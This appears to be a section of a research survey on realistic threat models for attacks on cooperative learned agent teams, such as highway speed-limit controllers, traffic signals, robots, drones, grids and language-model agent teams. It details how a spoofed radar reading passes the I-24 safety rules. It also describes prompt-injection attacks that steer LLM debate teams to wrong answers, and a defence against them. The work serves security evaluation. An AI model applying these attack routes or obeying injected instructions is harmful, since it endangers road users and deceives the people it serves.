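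## Which threat models fit deployed teams

Researchers who design attacks on cooperative teams disagree about which attacks are feasible, and each group tends to regard its own assumptions as the realistic ones.

In their paper on Adversarial Minority Influence, Li and colleagues call attacks on observations "highly impractical". They argue that an attacker would struggle to get the weights and gradients of a vehicle's model, or to change chosen pixels in its camera image at every step. They think a hostile participant is more feasible, because anyone can drive their own car among automated ones or contribute a worker to a shared computing cluster. An attacker could also hijack an agent.

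AdapAM and Misalign have since weakened the objection about weights, because both alter observations without access to the weights. The objection about pixels is fair for cameras, but many policies read only a short list of numbers from a few sensors. The private car is also a poor match for Li and colleagues' experiments, in which the attacker takes over a trained member that the others have learned to rely on. The car would be a stranger to the others, more like the traitors that CuDA2 added to a full StarCraft team. Hijacking matches the experiments better, but a hijacker would usually get the agent's weights too, and Li and colleagues' attacker doesn't have them.

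Chen and colleagues, who developed AdapAM, hold nearly the opposite view. They call permission to control an agent's actions "a rare case in practice" and expect real attackers only to alter observations, for example with a patch on a camera. But a patch stays the same once placed, while AdapAM picks an agent and computes a new change to its inputs at every step. That requires live access to every agent's data, and an attacker with that much access may well be able to send false commands too.

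Andam and colleagues doubt that an attacker could get a deployed policy's weights, and they think recorded observations are easier to obtain than observations paired with actions. They compare their Misalign attacker to someone who intercepts network traffic, and their Hadamard attacker to someone who spoofs satellite positioning or lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance. They leave aside how the attacker becomes able to alter observations.

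However, actions are often easier to record than observations. A bystander can watch a robot move without knowing what its sensors report. The comparison with spoofing is also loose, because the Hadamard attack needs a different pattern of changes for each agent, while a false positioning signal tends to mislead every receiver in range in the same way.

Lin and colleagues consider it realistic that an intruder could reach one node of a system but not the rest. This is true of someone who physically captures one robot, but less so of someone who finds a software flaw, since machines of the same model usually have the same flaws. In 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took remote control of a moving Jeep through its entertainment system, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The cars had not been trained to work as a team, but the same attack would have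 worked on many of them.

### Five questions to ask about an attack

"Realistic" covers several separate questions, and an attack can do well on one and badly on another.

- How does the attacker gain access? A sticker, a stolen password and a job at the company that trains the agents give very different powers.
- Does the same access bring knowledge? If it does, a test that withholds the knowledge makes the attacker too weak.
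- Can the access last for a whole episode? It must also be fast enough. Demontis and colleagues point out that an attacker may learn everything about a system a few seconds late, when its state has already changed.
- Would anyone notice? Operators can switch off a robot that behaves strangely, which few simulated attacks allow for.
- Does the attacker have a simulator good enough to train in? Adversarial Minority Influence and AdapAM both need long practice against the real policies.

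### Powers come in bundles

Papers usually choose the attacker's control and knowledge separately, but real attackers get them together, depending on how they break in.

| Way in | What the attacker can alter | What it learns on the way | What it may still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking part as an ordinary road user | Its own behaviour, and so what nearby agents see | Whatever is visible from there | Weights, sensor data, a simulator |
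| Spoofing a sensor from outside | Some inputs of the agents in range | Little or nothing | Weights, and the agents' true observations |
| Intercepting a network link | Messages or sensor data on that link | The same data, if it is not encrypted | Weights |
| Hijacking one robot | Its inputs, messages and actions | Its weights and its recorded history | Teammates' observations, a simulator |
| Taking over a central server | Every agent the server controls | Policies and live data | Possibly nothing |
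| Supplying or training an agent | The policy itself, before deployment | Weights, and often the simulator | Live access after deployment |

When a team shares one network, an attacker who hijacks one robot can learn the policies of the others. If the network has weights $\theta$ and takes the agent's identity as an input, agent $i$'s policy is $\pi_\theta(a \mid h_i, i)$. An attacker who copies $\theta$ from robot 1 can change the identity input to 2 and compute $\pi_\theta(a \mid h_2, 2)$, which is how robot 2 would respond to any history $h_2$. The attacker still doesn't know what robot 2 is currently seeing and has to estimate it from robot 1's view.

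The copied weights also give the attacker working copies of the teammates. The attacker then needs only a simulator of the surroundings to train a hostile policy. Because a hijacker of such a team could add gradients to the attack, the black-box limits in Li and colleagues' threat model are too strict for this case.

An attacker can control an agent without knowing its policy. Secure hardware may keep the weights unreadable even to someone who can send commands, and cutting into the wires to a robot's motors gives an attacker control of its actions but reveals nothing about its policy. A threat model that relies on such protection should include it as an assumption.

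### Highway speed limits

On Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, 67 learned controllers set the speed limits on electronic signs along 17 miles of the highway (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Real-World Deployment and Assessment*). The system went live on March 8, 2024, and made about 34 million decisions in its first six months.

The researchers trained eight agents with MAPPO in a traffic simulator and gave the resulting policy to every controller, so all 67 have the same weights. Each controller maximises its own reward, so they are not strictly a team with one shared reward, but part of each reward encourages neighbouring controllers to slow traffic smoothly.

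Every 30 seconds, each controller chooses a speed limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 miles per hour. It reads five numbers: the traffic speed and density measured by its own radar sensor, the same two measurements for the next controller upstream, and the limit just chosen by the next controller downstream. An attack on these inputs would be very different from one that slightly changes each of a StarCraft agent's 96 inputs.

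#### What an attacker could get

An attacker could start with close to white-box access to the policy, because Zhang and colleagues published the deployed algorithm with recorded inputs and outputs from a morning rush hour and show how to reproduce its decisions. Later releases of the software may differ. The actions are also public, since drivers can read them on the signs.

A threat model with exactly one compromised agent fits this system poorly, because a central program computes all the limits. An attacker who took over that program would control all 67 controllers. An attacker limited to one location would have to tamper with a radar unit or a sign.

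Suppose traffic is flowing at 65 mph, and an attacker makes one radar unit report a jam, so that its controller posts 30. A safety rule forbids any sign from showing more than 10 above the next sign downstream, so the three signs before it can show at most 40, 50 and 60. Drivers see 60, 50, 40 and then 30 over about a mile and a half, exactly as they would before a real jam. The false reading affects four signs, and the fifth can show 70 again.

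The safeguards work better against some false actions. If the attacker leaves the sensors alone and changes the policy's output to 30, another rule compares that output with the measured speed of 65 and raises the limit to 70, provided the next sign downstream shows at least 60. The rule doesn't help against a false reading, because it uses the same sensor. It also applies only when the policy chooses 30 or 70, so it wouldn't correct a false output of 40.

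In this example, an attacker who alters observations can lower the limit to 30, while one who alters the policy's output can lower it only to 40. This is consistent with the ordering argument, which compares false observations with control of the action that finally takes effect. An attacker who controlled the sign itself would bypass all these rules.

Averaging makes brief tampering less effective. The controllers receive speeds averaged over 90 seconds, so if traffic volume stays the same, one false 30-second reading of 10 and two true readings of 70 give an average of 50. The attacker would have to sustain the false reading for longer to simulate a bad jam.

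The traffic centre's software checks every speed limit against the rules before posting it, but a false warning that obeys the rules would pass. Comparing sensors would be a better test, because the radar units stand about 0.3 miles apart and neighbouring units would still report fast traffic.

*Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same system, measured how far the simulated traffic differed from real traffic and found the policy robust to the difference. If a simulator is good enough to train a policy that works on the road, an attacker may be able to use a similar simulator to train an attack on that policy.

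The threat model that best fits this system is therefore an attacker who knows the policy and makes large changes to the readings of one or a few sensors for several minutes. The consequences depend on drivers, many of whom may ignore a false limit. When the researchers trained the policy, they assumed that only 5% of drivers would comply.

### Traffic signals

Most recent research on learned traffic signals is still done in simulation. *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses traffic measured on a real corridor but tests its agents on a simulated copy. It describes reinforcement learning as largely untested on complex, coordinated signal plans. *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control* (2026) simulates a grid of 25 intersections and part of Monaco.

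Attackers can get into ordinary traffic signals, though. In 2014, Branden Ghena and colleagues at the University of Michigan, with a road agency's permission, took control of signals on a network of nearly 100 intersections. The network's radio links were unencrypted, and its equipment still had default passwords. The signals followed conventional programs, so this was not an attack on a learned team, but Lin and colleagues' assumption fails here too, because an intruder on the network could reach many nodes.

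The Michigan team couldn't turn conflicting lights green, because a separate hardware unit prevents that. Learned controllers can have similar protection. In the 2026 framework, each agent chooses only among signal phases that don't conflict, and the simulator enforces the timing and safety rules. A hostile agent could cause long queues but not directly cause collisions. Tests that let the agent choose any combination of lights would exaggerate the danger, unless the attacker could also disable the protection.

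Traffic-signal agents may be easy to copy and to mislead. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control* (2025) trains one shared policy for nine intersections. Each agent's input includes the current phase and timing of up to four neighbouring signals, so a hostile signal can put unusual values into its neighbours' observations by changing its lights. A suitable first test would be to compromise each intersection in turn, giving the attacker the shared weights and leaving the signals' hardware protection in place.

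### Road vehicles

In November 2022, researchers drove 100 partly automated cars on Interstate 24 to smooth out stop-and-go waves. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the control system. A central planner sent target speeds over the mobile phone network, and a controller in each car combined the target with local sensor data. Deep reinforcement learning was one of several techniques used for the car controllers, and the planner used other methods. The fleet was a real cooperative system with a learned component, but it had not learned all its behaviour as a team.

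Its structure suggests a different attack from those tested in StarCraft. The commercial traffic data arrived about three minutes late, so the planner corrected for the delay by combining it with the speed and position that each car reported to the server every second. A hijacked car could therefore do more harm by reporting false speeds than by driving badly, if the planner trusted its reports enough to change the other cars' targets. Few studies of learned teams have examined this kind of message attack by a trusted member.

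Other drivers can interfere without hacking anything. In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) trained a cruise controller whose only local traffic inputs are the speed and distance of the car in front. Whoever drives that car therefore largely controls the learned policy's observations. In the researchers' tests, 4% of vehicles were automated, so there were 24 ordinary vehicles for each automated one.

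Li and colleagues are right that this kind of access is easy to get, but it is also weak. The hostile driver can't access the policy's weights or the planner, and can influence nearby cars only until they change lanes. Lichtlé and colleagues found that their controller still worked without information about traffic further ahead. Missing information is easier to handle than false information, so the result doesn't show that the controller could withstand false information from the planner.

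### Warehouse robots and drones

Fleet size is a poor guide to exposure to these attacks. Amazon has the largest fleet of mobile robots and has announced its one-millionth. *DeepFleet* (2025), a company paper on its recent AI models for the fleet, describes neural networks that learn from past robot movements to predict future ones, while a central coordinator issues the tasks. These models were not trained by trial and error on a shared reward, so an attacker who hijacked one robot in a fleet run this way wouldn't get a team policy to copy.

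The models could still help an attacker, because a model that predicts how a fleet moves can serve as a simulator. Given a real starting point, the best *DeepFleet* model predicted the next 60 seconds with an average position error of 8.7 metres, and its estimate of the share of time robots are delayed by congestion was off by 3.4%. Someone who stole the model could study where a stopped robot would cause the worst jam. An outsider would have trouble building an equivalent, since the training data covered about five million robot-hours.

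Learned teams on physical robots are still mainly research projects. In *Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory*, Abdalwhab, Beltrame and St-Onge (2026) trained robots in simulation to divide up and visit factory machines, then ran the policies on real robots with their arms switched off. They say that deploying such teams in industry remains challenging. They also studied how sensitive the policy is to how often it sends commands. This matters for security because an attacker may be able to slow a network without being able to read or alter anything on it.

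Blocking all messages is a similarly crude attack. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss* (Sun, Xu and Malikopoulos, 2026) divides warehouse robots into groups and trains a predictor in each group to fill in missing information. A safety filter then changes any command that would break a safety constraint. In simulation, the method increased task completion when messages were lost. An attacker who replaces messages is harder to handle because the replacements look valid, so no information appears to be missing for the predictor to fill in.

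Drones and warehouse robots can be physically captured, so a sensible threat model for them is one hijacked team member whose weights the attacker knows. Li and colleagues attacked a team of ten gathering robots and showed that a hostile policy trained in simulation can work on hardware, but their robots were in a small arena where nobody intervened. In a warehouse, staff could remove a robot that kept blocking an aisle, so a fair test would count only the damage done before they removed it.

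Spoofing is the other documented route. In 2012, Todd Humphreys and colleagues at the University of Texas used false satellite signals to make a small helicopter drone descend. The drone flew alone and navigated by conventional means. If a whole swarm relied on satellite positioning, a similar signal could displace many members at once, which tests with one compromised drone wouldn't cover.

### Power grids

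Learned voltage control appears to be further from use. The survey *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Power Grids* (2024) describes deep reinforcement learning for local distribution grids as a proof of concept, "still far from practical deployment". An early paper, *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2019), tested a single agent rather than a team, on a simulated network with 14 connection points.

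In December 2015, intruders who had spent months inside the networks of Ukrainian electricity companies opened circuit breakers remotely and cut power to about 225,000 customers. The attack involved no learned controllers, but it supports the assumption that an attacker can have lasting access and detailed knowledge. It also raises doubts about the more elaborate attacks, because someone who can open the breakers has little need to compute small changes to a voltage controller's observations.

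Small changes would make more sense for an attacker who can reach only the measuring devices, or who wants to wear out equipment without being noticed. Testing false measurements from several substations would therefore be more useful for a future grid controlled by learned agents than testing one hostile agent with unlimited control. The limits on those measurements should come from the checks that grid operators already make, not from a perturbation budget borrowed from image recognition, which has no particular meaning for a grid.

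### Teams of language-model agents

An attacker can compromise a language-model agent through prompt injection, by hiding instructions in a web page or message that the agent reads and follows as if they came from its user. Sun and Wang give this as an example of how a member of a cooperative team might be silently compromised.

*Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies teams of ready-made language models that discuss a question over several rounds and then vote on the answer. The attacker controls some members by prompt injection and wants the team to choose a particular wrong answer. The models were not trained together on a shared reward, so they haven't learned to rely on each other's behaviour as StarCraft agents do. Damage measured in one kind of team is therefore a poor guide to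 damage in the other.

In most of the tests, hostile agents did more harm when they could see and support each other's arguments. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, the team using GPT-5-Nano answered 53.5% of questions correctly when the hostile agents worked separately and 39.25% when they cooperated. Across all nine combinations of model and test, the averages were 35.7% and 30.3%.

Prompt injection lets an attacker control an agent's messages without access to its weights. The attacker also doesn't need a simulator in the usual sense, since it can practise on the same model if that model is public. Keeping control may be harder. The hostile agents in this study read their allies' latest responses and adjust their strategy every round. Text hidden in one web page would have to contain that whole strategy and keep working while the agent read honest replies.

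Detection is also easier in language-model teams than in teams that exchange learned numerical messages, because the agents write in ordinary sentences. Luo and colleagues' defence uses another language model to check each sentence, correct false claims and exclude suspicious agents from the vote. In the cooperative attack on MMLU, it raised GPT-5-Nano's success rate from 39.25% to 80%. The defence works by checking claims, so it would help less against an agent that took a harmful action without mentioning it.

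If developers did train language-model agents together on a shared reward, the closest threat model would be a trusted insider that sends false messages. The insider should be able to write any message, because a small numerical limit on perturbations has no natural equivalent in text.

### The case for testing against the strongest attacker

Few deployed teams will face an attacker with unlimited control and complete knowledge, but testing against one is still worthwhile, partly because secrecy tends to fail. Cryptographers have long designed systems assuming that the enemy knows everything except the key, a rule known as Kerckhoffs's principle. The Interstate 24 policy is already public, a stolen robot may reveal the weights of a whole team, and attackers without the weights can train a surrogate.

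The other reason is that a guarantee against the strongest attacker also covers weaker ones. Let $\mathcal{Q}$ be the set of attacks in the test and $J(\pi, q)$ the expected return of team policy $\pi$ under attack $q$. Then

$$J(\pi, q) \;\ge\; \min_{q' \in \mathcal{Q}} J(\pi, q') \quad \text{for every } q \in \mathcal{Q}.$$

The right-hand side is the policy's security value, as Sun and Wang define it. Designers who know this value have a guarantee without having to guess which attack will occur.

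A robustness guarantee holds only for attacks inside the set it was defined for. A guarantee against one agent with unlimited hostile control does not cover a weak signal that slightly misleads every agent, and robustness on one channel often fails to carry over to another. Testing against an attacker with unlimited power in one respect therefore does not replace testing against attackers with different kinds of access.

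The true minimum is also hard to find. Demontis and colleagues say that white-box attacks are often unrealistic but useful for worst-case evaluation, because they give "empirical upper bounds" on performance loss. But the loss measured under an attack isn't a real upper bound, because only a proof or an exhaustive search can show that no other attack causes a larger loss.

Tests against a very strong attacker are most informative when the team does well, because a team that loses little performance will probably withstand weaker attacks of the same kind. If the team fails completely, we learn almost nothing about how it would handle weaker attacks. Most published attacks end in severe failure, so an operator can't use those results to estimate how much harm a spoofed sensor or a hostile driver would do.

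Another objection is the amount of training required. Training one attacker for each of the 67 speed-limit controllers takes 67 runs, while testing every pair takes 2,211 and every group of three takes 47,905. Developers can reduce the number by skipping combinations that no single break-in could reach, but that requires assumptions about which attacks are realistic.

Preparing for the worst attack can also make a team too cautious. Suppose policy A earns 10 normally and 1 under the worst attack, while policy B earns 5 either way. A designer who looks only at the worst case would choose B. If the attack occurs in a share $q$ of episodes, A earns $10 - 9q$ on average, which is more than 5 unless $q$ is above 5/9. When the attack is rare, choosing B gives up nearly half the team's normal return. B may still be the right choice if the return of 1 stands for a collision, because the average is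 then a poor measure of what matters.

Concentrating on the strongest attacker can also lead developers to neglect jamming, delays and faulty sensors, which take little skill to cause and can happen by accident. It is more useful to consider each way an attacker could gain access and assume the attacker has everything that access provides. For a stolen robot, that means its weights, its history and full control of its actions, but not its teammates' live observations. For a spoofed radar unit, it means large false readings at one location and knowledge of the policy if it is public. Also testing against an unlimited attacker can show how much the results depend on the protections that the other tests assume.
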